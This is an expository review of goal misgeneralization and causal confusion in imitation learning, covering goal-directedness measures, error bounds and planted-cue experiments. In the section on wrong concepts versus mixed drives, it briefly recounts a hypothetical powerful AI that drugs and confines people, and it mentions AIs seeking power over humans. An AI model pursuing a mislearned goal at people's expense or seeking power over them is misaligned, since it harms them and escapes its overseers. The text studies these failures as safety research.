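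The case against saying the classifier has a goal is that it has no skill separate from that goal. When a game-playing agent runs to the wrong place, its jumping and dodging are plainly intact and could serve the right goal. The classifier only responds to snow, and its labels have no effect on the snow. Calling this competent pursuit of the wrong goal and calling it incompetence at recognising huskies describe the same fact, and no further observation of its labels would favour either description.

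An imitation-learned robot is trained like a classifier, but its output moves objects, and the moved objects appear in its next camera image. This means we can ask whether the robot would still have reached the same result if something had got in its way, which we can't ask about a classifier. So Langosco and colleagues' caution is reasonable for image labelling but is a poor reason to exclude imitation learning. The test should be whether the system acts repeatedly on its surroundings, however it learned to do so.

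### Scoring outcomes instead of actions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure that can leave actions out of the objective. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. A tester first chooses an outcome and a utility function over it. The next step is to model agents that pursue this utility with every degree of skill, and that are otherwise as random as possible. MEG is the improvement in prediction that the best-fitting of these agents gives over guessing at random:

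$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \Big(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big].$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of available actions, and $\pi_\beta$ is a model agent with skill $\beta$. The agent acts at random when $\beta$ is 0 and perfectly when $\beta$ is infinite.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. With a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the model agent with $\beta = \ln 2$ fits best because it also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average log-probability it assigns to the mouse's moves is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$, against $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$ for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse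 that moves at random scores 0.

The same arithmetic applies to a simplified version of the arm. Suppose it chooses between a bowl and a plate, always gets its choice onto the cabinet, and receives instructions that name each object half the time. MacDermott and colleagues note that for a system that takes instructions, the utility function should be able to depend on the instruction as well as the result.

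| The arm's behaviour | MEG for "the named object is on the cabinet" | MEG for "the bowl is on the cabinet" |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves the bowl | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always moves the named object | 0.69 | 0 |
| Moves the named object 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always moves the bowl, and every instruction names the bowl | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The first row quantifies a wrong goal. In the last row, every demonstration comes with an instruction to fetch the bowl, so an arm that follows instructions and an arm that always fetches the bowl behave identically, and both score 0.69 on both objectives. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour only in the conditions where it was measured, and they suggest that intervening on the system might separate true goals from ones that merely correlate with them.

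The outcome used to score a policy must not just restate the policy's actions, because any policy without randomness can get the top score with respect to its own actions. The brake-light car, for example, never brakes in use, so its brake light stays off and it scores 0.69 per decision for "keep the light off". The light is outside the network and the car's actions affect it, but it only shows whether the brake pedal was pressed.

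Reaching a target is also poor evidence that a policy has a goal if the target is too easy to reach. In an experiment on a grid of 40 squares, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area from one square to four. The MEG score for reaching it fell because more policies would have done well by accident. They warn that MEG may be impractical to compute in large settings, and that it requires being able to try different policies in the environment.

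### Whether the fit is all there is

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from difficulties like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Part of Rajcic and Søgaard's case concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. An arm that keeps fetching the bowl might be after that bowl, any round object, or whatever usually goes on the cabinet. Several of these descriptions can predict the behavior equally well, and they think each may then be valid in its own context. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Random movement then looks the same as determined pursuit of the black hole, and whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on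 how one chooses to model the outcome.

Experiments can answer many of the questions about fineness, however. A tester can replace the bowl with a saucer and see whether the arm goes for it. Each test rules out some descriptions, though others always remain. A relation between a model and a system can also be objective, as the fit between a map and a coastline is. The sceptical argument does show that "this robot has a wrong goal" is incomplete without the list of outcomes the tester compared. Rajcic and Søgaard do not reject goal measures as practical tools, but they recommend watching how behaviour unfolds in simulations under varying constraints, including whether it persists.

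### Allowing for what a policy can do

A clumsy policy may miss its outcome often and so look as if it hardly has a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures such as MEG mix up capability and goal-directedness in this way. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's capabilities for a given goal, and score it as

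$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]},$$

where $R_\pi$ is the policy's performance, $R_{\pi_0}$ is that of random actions, and the maximum is over policies $\pi_c$ with the same capabilities. They estimate this maximum by testing each part of the task separately.

Two hypothetical robot arms show why this is useful for telling wrong goals from lost capabilities. Each is told to put a plate on a cabinet, a task that random movement never completes. The first arm can pick up a plate in 80% of attempts and place a plate it is holding in 90%, so it could complete the task in about 72% of runs. It never does, because it reaches for the bowl instead, so its GD is 0. The second arm can pick up a plate in 25% of attempts and place it in 80%, so it could complete the task in 20% of runs. It does so, and its GD is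 1. Success rates alone would show that both arms perform poorly, but not that only the first has a skill it fails to use.

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues applied the measure to eight language models, which had to stack imaginary blocks after taking noisy measurements of their heights. The models took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but then took only one.

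The method works only for a task that divides into parts, and it tests only the goal that the tester specifies. A GD of 0 for the plate task does not show that the arm is trying to get the bowl. If the first arm never picked up a plate under any instruction, its measured capability would also be zero and the ratio would be undefined. Shah and colleagues' requirement that a system be capable of the intended task has the same problem.

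### Disturbing the robot

These arguments suggest testing a policy by knocking it off course. A policy pursuing an outcome should change its movements and still reach that outcome, whereas one with only a habit should repeat its movements and reach a different outcome. Everitt and colleagues draw on a similar distinction in psychology, where habitual behaviour is relatively insensitive to the value of its result.

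They also used disturbances. In one task, each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and the status updates sometimes included an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. In another, a tower of blocks collapsed partway through building, and the model could rebuild it or give up.

To test the arm, a tester would first list possible outcomes, such as the bowl on the cabinet, the plate on the cabinet, and the gripper at its usual end point. During a run, the tester would then slide the bowl aside, or take it out of the gripper and put it back on the table. An arm that only replayed a recorded motion would carry nothing to the cabinet. An arm that goes back for the bowl and delivers it is pursuing "bowl on the cabinet" in Dennett's sense, and if the instruction named the plate, it is pursuing the wrong goal. Such an arm adapts its movements to deliver the bowl, but it delivers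 the bowl regardless of the instruction. Chen and colleagues' nine trials with swapped and shifted objects are a mild version of this test.

The disturbance should be one that the demonstrations don't contain. People sometimes drop things and pick them up again while recording, so a policy that goes back for a dropped bowl may be copying them, just as a large enough table of moves could include moves for the reversed rules.

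Even simple systems can pass the test. A thermostat passes because it heats for longer if someone opens a window, and a control loop that steers a gripper towards a patch of colour would pass too. Evidence of planning requires a harder disturbance, such as a box placed so that the arm has to move away from the bowl before it can reach it. A loop that only ever reduces the distance to the bowl would get stuck behind the box.

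A failure is ambiguous too, because the arm may be unable to grasp the bowl in its new position or may misjudge where the bowl is. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate grid mazes. On average, about 58% of its wrong moves would have been right if the maze had matched the rough map they recovered from its activations.

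The result for the brake-light car is clearer here than under the formal definitions. The car is not pursuing "stop the car", because its rule ignores speed and it will not press the pedal harder if someone weakens its brakes. The other candidate goal is "keep the pedal in step with the light". Only one movement achieves this at any moment, so the car has no alternative if something blocks that movement. A rule linking the light to the pedal already predicts everything that this goal would.

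### One wrong concept or a mixture of drives

A policy that keeps reaching the same outcome when disturbed can still be wrong in different ways. In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Soares imagines an AI that tells jokes and buys flowers during training and appears to want people to be happy. In one version, it does care about "making people happy" but has the wrong concept of happiness, and once it is powerful it locks everyone in cells and drugs them with opiates. In the other, it never cared about happiness. It had several other drives, such as for energy and memory, which together happened to produce pleasant behaviour. With more power, those drives no longer produce that behaviour, and it spends its resources on other things.

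Soares complains that Ngo and colleagues call both cases "goal misgeneralization", and thinks the word fits the mixture especially badly. Primates who invent condoms never had a concept of genetic fitness to extend in the wrong direction. Ngo and colleagues' definition allows for several goals that interact in complicated ways, but it doesn't separate the two cases as Soares wants.

The replies to Soares disagree about what counts as goal misgeneralization. A co-author of the definition in Langosco and colleagues' paper would not apply the term to the opiates case, because drugging people still does well on the training objective. On this view, the fault is in the objective. This argument applies less well to imitation, where no reward function extends to new situations. Another commenter sees only a difference of degree between one clean wrong goal and "a thousand shards of desire".

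Even a difference of degree can affect what a robot does. An arm that has learned the wrong concept of "plate", such as anything round and white, should reach for round white things in every kitchen. An arm with a mixture of tendencies, such as heading for the cabinet, closing on whatever is easy to grip and following the usual path, should get different results in different scenes, depending on which tendency is strongest there. Arghal and colleagues observed a mild mixture in their language model when they added a key to the maze but no door for it to open. The model still reached its goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17%, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They conjecture that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

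A mixture need not be a disaster. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives the example of image classifiers, which make some mistakes that no human would but can be reliable enough to use, even outside their training conditions. It also calls relying on this extremely dangerous with AIs that are smarter than people and could seek power over them. A kitchen robot raises the more ordinary question of which remedy to choose. Demonstrations with square plates and white bowls might correct a wrong concept of "plate". They would help much less if the arm has no concept of a plate and has simply always found one at the end of its usual path.

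## What mathematics says about errors in imitation learning

More demonstrations fix some failures of imitation learning but barely reduce others, and mathematics partly explains why. Theorists have described two ways a policy can predict an expert's actions almost perfectly and still fail when it acts on its own. One is compounding error. The other is reliance on a feature that accompanied the expert's action without causing it, because a third factor, called a confounder, caused both.

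### How small mistakes add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the extra cost of imitation that grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states the expert visits. If $J(\pi)$ is the learner's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ the expert's, then

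$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

Along the expert's path, the expected number of disagreements between learner and expert over $T$ steps is $T\varepsilon$, so the chance of at least one is at most $T\varepsilon$. The learner's run is the same as the expert's unless they disagree. A disagreement may take the learner to a state that no demonstration covered, where its low error rate guarantees nothing. At worst, its cost for the whole task is then $T$, the maximum. Multiplying the chance of a disagreement by this cost gives $T^2\varepsilon$.

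Janson's lecture slides *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (2024) give an example that nearly reaches this limit. From a starting state, one action leads to a good state that gives a reward of 1 per step, and another leads to a bad state that gives none. The expert goes to the good state and stays there. The learner takes the wrong action at the start with probability $T\varepsilon$ and then stays in the bad state. Otherwise, it copies the expert perfectly. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, it agrees with the expert on 99.9% of the expert's steps. But in 10% of runs it takes the wrong action and loses all 99 units of reward, so its average loss is 9.9, just under the bound of $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$.

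The mistakes need not all fall on one critical step. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example from Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. With the same error rate and length, the formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes when the program uses its own predictions as input, compared with 0.1 when it is given the correct previous item each time.

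For long tasks, the upper bound is often too high to be useful. In the invented minute of driving with the brake light, the rule "brake if and only if the light is on" was wrong on two of 600 frames. The bound is then $600^2 \times 2/600 = 1{,}200$, which is twice the maximum possible for a run of 600 frames.

### Corrections on the learner's own path

Much of the trouble comes from measuring $\varepsilon$ on the expert's states instead of the learner's. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), an algorithm that measures it on the learner's states. DAgger trains a policy on the demonstrations and runs it. The expert then gives the right action for each state the policy reached. The algorithm adds these answers to the data, retrains on everything collected so far, and repeats.

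The improved bound uses a number $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the learner's error rate on its own states is $\varepsilon$, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $T = 100$ and mistakes that the expert can correct at a cost of at most five units ($u = 5$), the extra cost is at most 0.5, compared with the bound of 10 for plain cloning. DAgger needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$ to come within a constant of this kind of guarantee. The guarantee can be weaker if mistakes are irreversible, as when a robot drops a glass, because $u$ can then be as large as $T$ and the bound again grows with $T^2$. It can also be weaker because the learner may reach stranger states than the expert does, and the best achievable $\varepsilon$ may be larger there.

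Correcting a robot in this way is also difficult in practice. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) point out in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that the person has to supply quick, precise controls without feeling their effect, because the robot is following its own policy.

### Later revisions

The original bound grows with the square of the task's length partly because it counts errors per step. In Janson's example, the learner leaves the expert's path in a tenth of runs and loses a tenth of the reward. If we instead counted the runs in which the learner leaves the expert's path, the loss as a share of the total reward would not grow with the length of the task.

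Foster and others used a measure of this kind in 2024. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) explains that this work showed the penalty for long tasks can disappear in some situations if training minimises the log-loss. The log-loss, which is the usual loss for language models, is low when the model gives the recorded action a high probability. A long task can still be hard to learn, but its length need not multiply the error.

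Simchowitz and colleagues then showed why this favorable result may not apply to robots. It requires the learner to match the expert's action exactly most of the time. That is feasible for words or chess moves, but a steering angle is a real number, and a learner will almost never match it exactly. In their example, a learner estimates a smooth function on an interval from $n$ perfect samples. Its typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, but its chance of an exact match at a new point stays at zero.

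Their main theorem concerns systems that look easy to control, in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and from $n$ demonstrations a learner can get its error on the expert's states down to about $\varepsilon_n$. Even so, for any method that returns a similarly simple policy, there is a problem in the family on which the error in use is at least

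$$C\,\min\{1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\; 1/(ML^2)\}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and $L$ and $M$ limit how abruptly the policy's actions can change. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 131 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. In the proof, the learner could be in either of two systems, each with its own expert, and has too little data to tell which. Copying the wrong expert would destabilise the system, while doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not imitate either expert.

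This result need not hold for more complicated policies. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one of their difficult systems and found that ordinary cloning built up large errors. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by refining random noise, did better, and committing to four or eight actions at a time helped further. Sending no commands at all did better than every learned policy in the end, because the system settles by itself. They also prove that ordinary cloning is enough if the demonstrations are spread widely around the expert's usual path. But if the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

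π0.5 produces a stretch of movement at a time and starts from noise, so it has both of the features that helped in the simulation. Its designers have other reasons for using them, and the theorem doesn't reveal how much drift remains in a kitchen.

### A common cause in the past

All these bounds count disagreements without asking why the learner disagrees. De Haan and colleagues drew a causal graph to answer that. The observation at time $t$ consists of features $X_1^t, \dots, X_n^t$. Some of them are causes of the expert's action $A^t$, such as the pedestrian, and the rest are nuisance variables, such as the brake light. The previous observation and action, $Z^t = [X^{t-1}, A^{t-1}]$, influence all of the features:

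$$Z^t \to X^t_{\text{pedestrian}} \to A^t, \qquad Z^t \to X^t_{\text{light}}.$$

The light and the action are correlated because both depend on the past, but no arrow runs from the light to the action. In the first version of the paper, de Haan and colleagues called the light a confounder. In the final version, they use that word only for the past.

Suppose the expert in the invented minute of driving brakes exactly when a pedestrian is in the road, and the light lags by one frame.

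| Pedestrian in the road | Light | Frames | Expert | "Brake if the light is on" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | On | 29 | Brakes | Brakes |
| Yes | Off | 1 | Brakes | Drives on |
| No | On | 1 | Drives on | Brakes |
| No | Off | 569 | Drives on | Drives on |

In these recordings, the expert brakes in 29 of the 30 frames with the light on, or 97%. If someone switched the light on by hand at random moments, the expert would still brake only when there was a pedestrian, which is 5% of the time. The first figure is $p(A \mid X)$, the probability of $A$ when $X is observed, and the second is $p(A \mid do(X))$, the probability of $A$ when someone sets $X$ from outside. A policy can match the first almost perfectly and get the second badly wrong, because the recordings hardly ever separate the light from the pedestrian. When the policy drives, its own actions separate them, and the situation in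 the second row of the table, a pedestrian with the light off, goes from one frame in 600 to every frame with a pedestrian.

Each of the $n$ features may or may not be a cause, so there are $2^n$ possible graphs, each with its own candidate policy. Ten features give 1,024 candidates. De Haan and colleagues compressed the images of some video games into 30 numbers, which gives more than a billion candidates. They prove that under mild assumptions a learner can match the expert's response to every intervention only if it has the right graph.

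Statistical tests on recordings often can't find that graph. A standard test checks whether a feature still helps to predict the action once the past is known. De Haan and colleagues tried it on MountainCar, a simple simulated task in which a car has to get up a hill. Before they accounted for the past, the two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the action, and the planted nuisance carried 0.654. Afterwards all three carried less than 0.03 bits, and the nuisance carried the most. This happens because the car's position and speed follow exactly from the previous moment, so a learner that knows the past gains nothing from observing them. De Haan and colleagues therefore search for the graph by intervening, either by asking the expert about selected states or by running candidate policies and comparing their rewards.

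### A dispute about the word "causal"

Spencer and colleagues think this diagnosis is wrong. The learner in the graph above can observe everything that matters. If $X$ includes both the pedestrian and the light, $p(A \mid X)$ equals $p(A \mid do(X))$, so there is no confounding in the technical sense. Cloning would recover the expert's behaviour given a flexible enough network and unlimited data covering every combination of features. They attribute the failure to limited data or to a network that cannot represent the expert's policy. Either one makes some errors unavoidable, and the learner makes them where they do the most harm, on a cue that its own actions will change.

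The table partly supports them. A thousand hours of similar driving would contain 120,000 frames in which the light and the pedestrian disagree, which is plenty to learn from. But those frames would make up only 0.3% of the data, so a network that can't fit all the data could get them wrong with little increase in its average error.

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three levels of difficulty. In the easy case, the learner can represent the expert's policy, and enough data will drive the error to zero. In the hard case, it cannot, and its mistakes take it to states the expert never visits, so an error of order $T^2\varepsilon$ is unavoidable without an expert to consult. Between these is what they call the "Goldilocks" case, in which the learner is imperfect but the expert visits every state at least occasionally. If the learner visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the expert,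 the extra cost of cloning is at most

$$\min(TCu\varepsilon,\; T^2\varepsilon).$$

The brake-light rule fits this middle case if we track only the pedestrian and the light. Suppose a pedestrian is again in the road for 30 frames while the policy drives. The policy meets the combination of pedestrian and unlit light 30 times as often as the expert did, so $C = 30$. If cost counts the frames on which policy and expert would act differently, $u = 1$ and the bound is $600 \times 30 \times 2/600 = 60$. The actual number of such frames is 30. The bound of 60 is much more informative than the earlier figure of 1,200, though counting frames doesn't measure what happens to the pedestrian.

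In the Goldilocks case, a simulator can replace the expert. One can run the learner in it, find the states it visits too often, and give the demonstrations of those states more weight in training. In the car example, the one frame in which the expert braked with the light off gets about 30 times its usual weight. Spencer and colleagues prove that such reweighting reduces the error to order $T\varepsilon$. They also trained policies by cloning 25 expert runs on each of seven standard control tasks, and the policies nearly always performed within the expert's margin of error. They conclude that the usual benchmarks are too easy to show compounding at all, which is a reason not to treat good benchmark scores as evidence against it.

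### Causes the learner cannot observe

Spencer and colleagues accept the causal diagnosis when the learner's observations leave out a real cause. If the driver could see a pedestrian behind a parked van but the camera could not, the brake light might be the best predictor available, and more recordings wouldn't change that. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as the general case when the expert observes something the imitator doesn't.

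One response is to infer the missing information from earlier observations. Shao (2025) does this in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, and must also keep the policy from learning noise that affected both the expert's actions and the record. The car example shows the difficulty, because the history that might reveal a hidden pedestrian also contains the previous action.

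Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, tested how an imitator performs when it gets the right variables. A simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", has to cross a maze. The expert knows which way the robot faces, while the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. During the demonstrations, the wind affects both the compass and the robot's movement, so a compass reading of "east" may coincide with a right turn. When the wind changes, an imitator that relies on the compass steers into walls. Methods that used every available variable succeeded in almost no runs.

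Tagor and colleagues used a rule from causal theory to decide which variables are safe, and it excluded the compass. Plain cloning on the remaining variables reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, where successful runs took about 300 steps. It reached 71.2% in a large maze, where they took about 700. The robot set off along the expert's path, drifted away from it and could not get back. In a task with a humanoid body and more than 1,000 steps, cloning reached only 30.8%, though the different body may account for some of that drop.

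Removing the misleading variable left the drift in place, which is unusually clear evidence that the two mechanisms are separate. However, the rule requires a causal diagram of the task. Tagor and colleagues had one because they built their environments, but nobody has one for a camera image of a kitchen.

### Drift and systematic error

Compounding error predicts that a run begins well and then deteriorates, and that mistakes become more likely the longer it lasts. Small differences at the start should change where the run goes wrong, and putting the robot back in a familiar position should help. Confounding predicts the same mistake whenever the cue doesn't match the true cause, even on the first step. Putting the robot back doesn't help if the cue is still misleading, but masking the cue or setting it by hand should change the behaviour at once.

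Real failures can combine the two. Spencer and colleagues describe a car that has learned to repeat its previous action. It brakes once by mistake at a traffic light, then keeps braking because it has just braked. The brake-light car uses nearly the same cue and never brakes. One bad rule can therefore produce opposite behaviour, depending on how the run starts. A repeatable mistake can also occur without a misleading cue. For example, a badly calibrated camera can make an arm reach two centimetres too high every time.

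The bounds compare the learner and expert in the same environment on the same distribution of tasks, so they don't cover failures that appear only when the tasks change. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the extra cost is zero too. But the arm that delivers a bowl when asked for a plate might have matched its demonstrations perfectly and failed only when the instruction changed. The causal graph is a better tool for analyzing this failure, because a new instruction in a familiar scene is an intervention on one input.

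Neither theory represents a goal. In the bounds, $\varepsilon$ counts actions that differ from the expert's, so a dropped plate may count as much as a neatly delivered bowl. The causal graph ends at the expert's next action and includes no outcome that could serve as the policy's goal. Tagor and colleagues' ant shows that a systematic mistake need not reflect a wrong goal. Its error had a regular cause, the compass, but the imitators that relied on the compass did not move coherently or head for another part of the maze. Calling a repeatable mistake a wrong goal also requires evidence that the policy competently brings about some other result.

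## Experiments that plant a misleading cue in training

An experimenter who plants a misleading cue in training knows in advance what mistake to look for. The cue accompanies the right action in the training data but not afterwards, and the policy's score falls. A lower score alone doesn't show whether the policy has lost its skill or is using it for something else. Two reinforcement-learning studies measured enough to tell the difference, and they provide a standard for judging the imitation experiments.

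### Measuring skill in the coin game

In the coin game, CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They counted capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck, separately from wrong-goal failures, in which it reached the end of the level without the coin. They counted deaths and stalls on levels like those in training, which checks that the agent had the skill to begin with. On levels with the coin moved, an agent that got past the enemies to the far end still had the skill.

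Even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would collect an invisible coin by accident. Their agents collected the real coin more often than that, so it still had some influence on them.

Each training level ends at a wall on the right, so "move right" and "go to the wall" fit the training runs equally well. To tell them apart, the experimenters made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, which supports "move right". The agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, so inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have given the wrong answer.

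Agents did much better once 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. The percentage needed varies by environment. In similar experiments with a mouse in a maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that standard training needed about 10% of such levels in two environments and about 1% in a third. Methods that select levels on which the agent falls far short of the best possible score needed fewer.

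Langosco and colleagues tested a variant that resembles the choice between a bowl and a plate. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Reaching either object takes the same navigation skill, so the choice shows whether the agent had learned to follow color or shape.

### Scoring the proxy as well as the task

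Abdel Sadek and colleagues also measured how well their agents achieved the proxy. In one of their mazes, the mouse gets a point for reaching the cheese, which is in the top left corner in most training levels. They wrote a second reward function, never used in training, that gives a point for reaching that corner. On levels designed to separate the two goals, agents that had seen few such levels in training did poorly on the true goal but scored highly on the proxy.

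An invented example shows why the extra score is useful. Suppose two mice each find the cheese in 10% of test mazes, but one reaches the corner in 90% of them and the other in only 10%. They score the same on the intended task, but the first can still find its way around a maze and the second apparently can't.

A high proxy score is good evidence of a wrong goal if an aimless policy would rarely score that high. A low score is less informative because it is evidence against only the proxy that the tester thought of.

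Researchers usually test imitation in simulators that already score the intended task. They could also score a proxy by adding one function, without retraining. Most haven't, probably because they study misleading cues as a cause of poor performance, which the task score already measures. The task score alone isn't enough to classify a failure as a wrong goal or a lost capability.

Lost skill may also be more common in these experiments because many imitation experiments use a single task with little variation. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization requires varied training, since an agent trained on too few situations tends to memorise sequences of actions that stop working when anything changes.

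### The previous action as a planted cue

De Haan and colleagues used the expert's previous action as the misleading cue. In MountainCar, where a simulated car has to get up a hill, and Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot, they added the previous action to the list of numbers that the policy receives, without marking which number it was. In three Atari games, they drew it as a digit in the lower left of the screen. Comparison policies had the same network design and demonstrations, but received random noise instead of the extra number, or images without the digit.

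The previous action misleads a policy for the same reason the brake light does. Given enough demonstrations, policies without the cue came close to the expert's score, while policies with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the digit reduced the error on held-out demonstrations but made the policy play worse.

De Haan and colleagues then searched for the features the expert used. They trained one network with a random selection of its inputs hidden each time, so that it learned to act on any subset. They ran it with different subsets hidden, recorded the total score of each run, and used linear regression to estimate how much each input helped or hurt. The search increasingly favoured subsets containing the inputs that helped. In MountainCar and Hopper, tens of runs were enough to find the true causes and drop the previous action.

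For the Atari games, they allowed 1,000 runs and first compressed each image into 30 numbers. The compression alone lowers performance somewhat. The table lists the game scores.

| Game | No digit | With digit | No digit, compressed | With digit, compressed | With digit, compressed, after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 15.0 | −4.0 | 12.3 | −4.0 | 11.6 |
| Enduro | 39.5 | 30.5 | 36.7 | 28.2 | 32.4 |
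| UpNDown | 80.9 | 24.8 | 54.5 | 24.0 | 66.3 |

To check what the search had found in Pong, the researchers replaced the rejected features with random values and rebuilt the image. The ball and paddles stayed the same, while the digit changed or became unreadable. This is good evidence that the search removed the planted cue and kept what matters. However, recordings alone are not enough for the search because it also uses the game's score. Asking the expert instead of using the score helped in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games.

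De Haan and colleagues also tested a method that lets the policy practise in the environment until its runs resemble the expert's. On Hopper, the policy did about equally well with and without the cue, though it needed about 1,500 practice runs. The cue therefore seems to harm policies that learn only from situations the expert's actions produced.

These experiments measured behaviour only by the task's reward. Lost capability is still the most plausible reading for MountainCar. The car's engine is too weak to take it straight up the hill, so the car has to rock back and forth, and a policy that keeps repeating its last push can't do that. The task also has no other destination that the car might skilfully reach. Much the same is true of Hopper, where a policy either keeps hopping forward or doesn't.

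The Atari results are harder to classify. A Pong policy that never returned the ball would lose by 21 points, so an average of −4 means the policy kept much of its skill. The Enduro policy kept about three quarters of its score. In UpNDown, players earn points in more than one way, such as collecting flags and jumping on other cars, so a low total score doesn't show whether the policy drives badly or drives well towards the wrong things.

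The success of the search also does not show that the original policies had an unused skill, because the network that played well after the search was trained with random inputs hidden, and the original policies were not. A more direct test, like masking the dashboard for the brake-light car, would be to erase the digit from a finished policy's screen, train the policy briefly and measure how quickly its performance recovers.

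### Using the expert's gaze

*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) repeated the digit experiment on a larger scale, using 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games and a record of where on the screen they were looking. Plain cloning scored lower with the digit in all 15 games. It lost about 27% of its score in the median game, 64% in DemonAttack and only 1% in Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. The loss in Freeway was probably small because the right move is nearly always to go forward, so repeating the last action does little harm.

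Their method, GABRIL, uses players' gaze as a hint about which parts of the image matter. During training, it adds a penalty when the network's activity is concentrated away from where the player looked. Players have no reason to look at the digit, so the penalty steers the network away from it. The policy doesn't need gaze data after training.

With the digit on screen, GABRIL scored 27% better than plain cloning on average, but in 11 of the 15 games it still scored lower than plain cloning did without the digit. It also scored 13% better on average when there was no digit, so not all of its benefit comes from removing the planted cue. In a driving simulator, on tasks chosen for their potential to cause causal confusion, it improved the driving score by about 8%.

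Banayeeanzade and colleagues report game scores and a driving score that combines route completion, collisions and other measures. These scores don't measure whether a policy that did badly was still doing something else well, so their results can't be classified either. Some of the games would suit a proxy score. In Seaquest, for example, a submarine shoots enemies and rescues divers, and a tester could count each separately.

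Their method also has a limit that restricts what the digit experiments can show. A digit occupies one place on the screen, so a network can learn to ignore that place. But a policy that receives several frames can infer its previous action from how the whole scene has moved, and ignoring one part of the image would not prevent this. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say GABRIL is not designed for this problem.

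### Policies that copy themselves

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) trained policies on six simulated control tasks without planting a cue. Each policy received two consecutive observations of a robot's joint positions. A network can recover the previous action from the difference between the two. The history also helps with the task itself, because a single observation doesn't show how fast the joints are moving.

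To detect copying, Wen and colleagues trained a small separate network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. A policy that copies its own past actions should be easier to predict than the expert, and the cloned policies were in all six tasks. The prediction error was about five times smaller for the policy than for the expert on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, and nearly 40 times smaller on a humanoid robot. Across the tasks, the more predictable a policy was relative to the expert, the smaller the share of the expert's reward it tended to earn.

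A weakness of this test is that a stuck robot may also act very predictably, so predictability could be a result of failure instead of its cause. Removing the cue gives stronger evidence. Wen and colleagues trained the policy against an adversary, a second network trained to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and the policy learns features that make this difficult. The adversary also receives the correct next action, so training does not push the policy to discard information that the previous and next actions share.

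In Hopper, this adversary alone raised the average reward from 293 to 683, although it made the policy about ten times worse at predicting the expert's actions on held-out data. Also limiting how much information the features could carry raised the reward to 1,086, while the expert's was 1,780. These gains suggest that copying caused a substantial part of the failure.

In five of the six tasks, plain cloning still did better with two observations than with one. In HalfCheetah, the average reward rose from −38 to 820. Causal confusion therefore doesn't necessarily make a policy perform worse with more information, because the policy can gain more from the history than it loses by copying its own previous actions.

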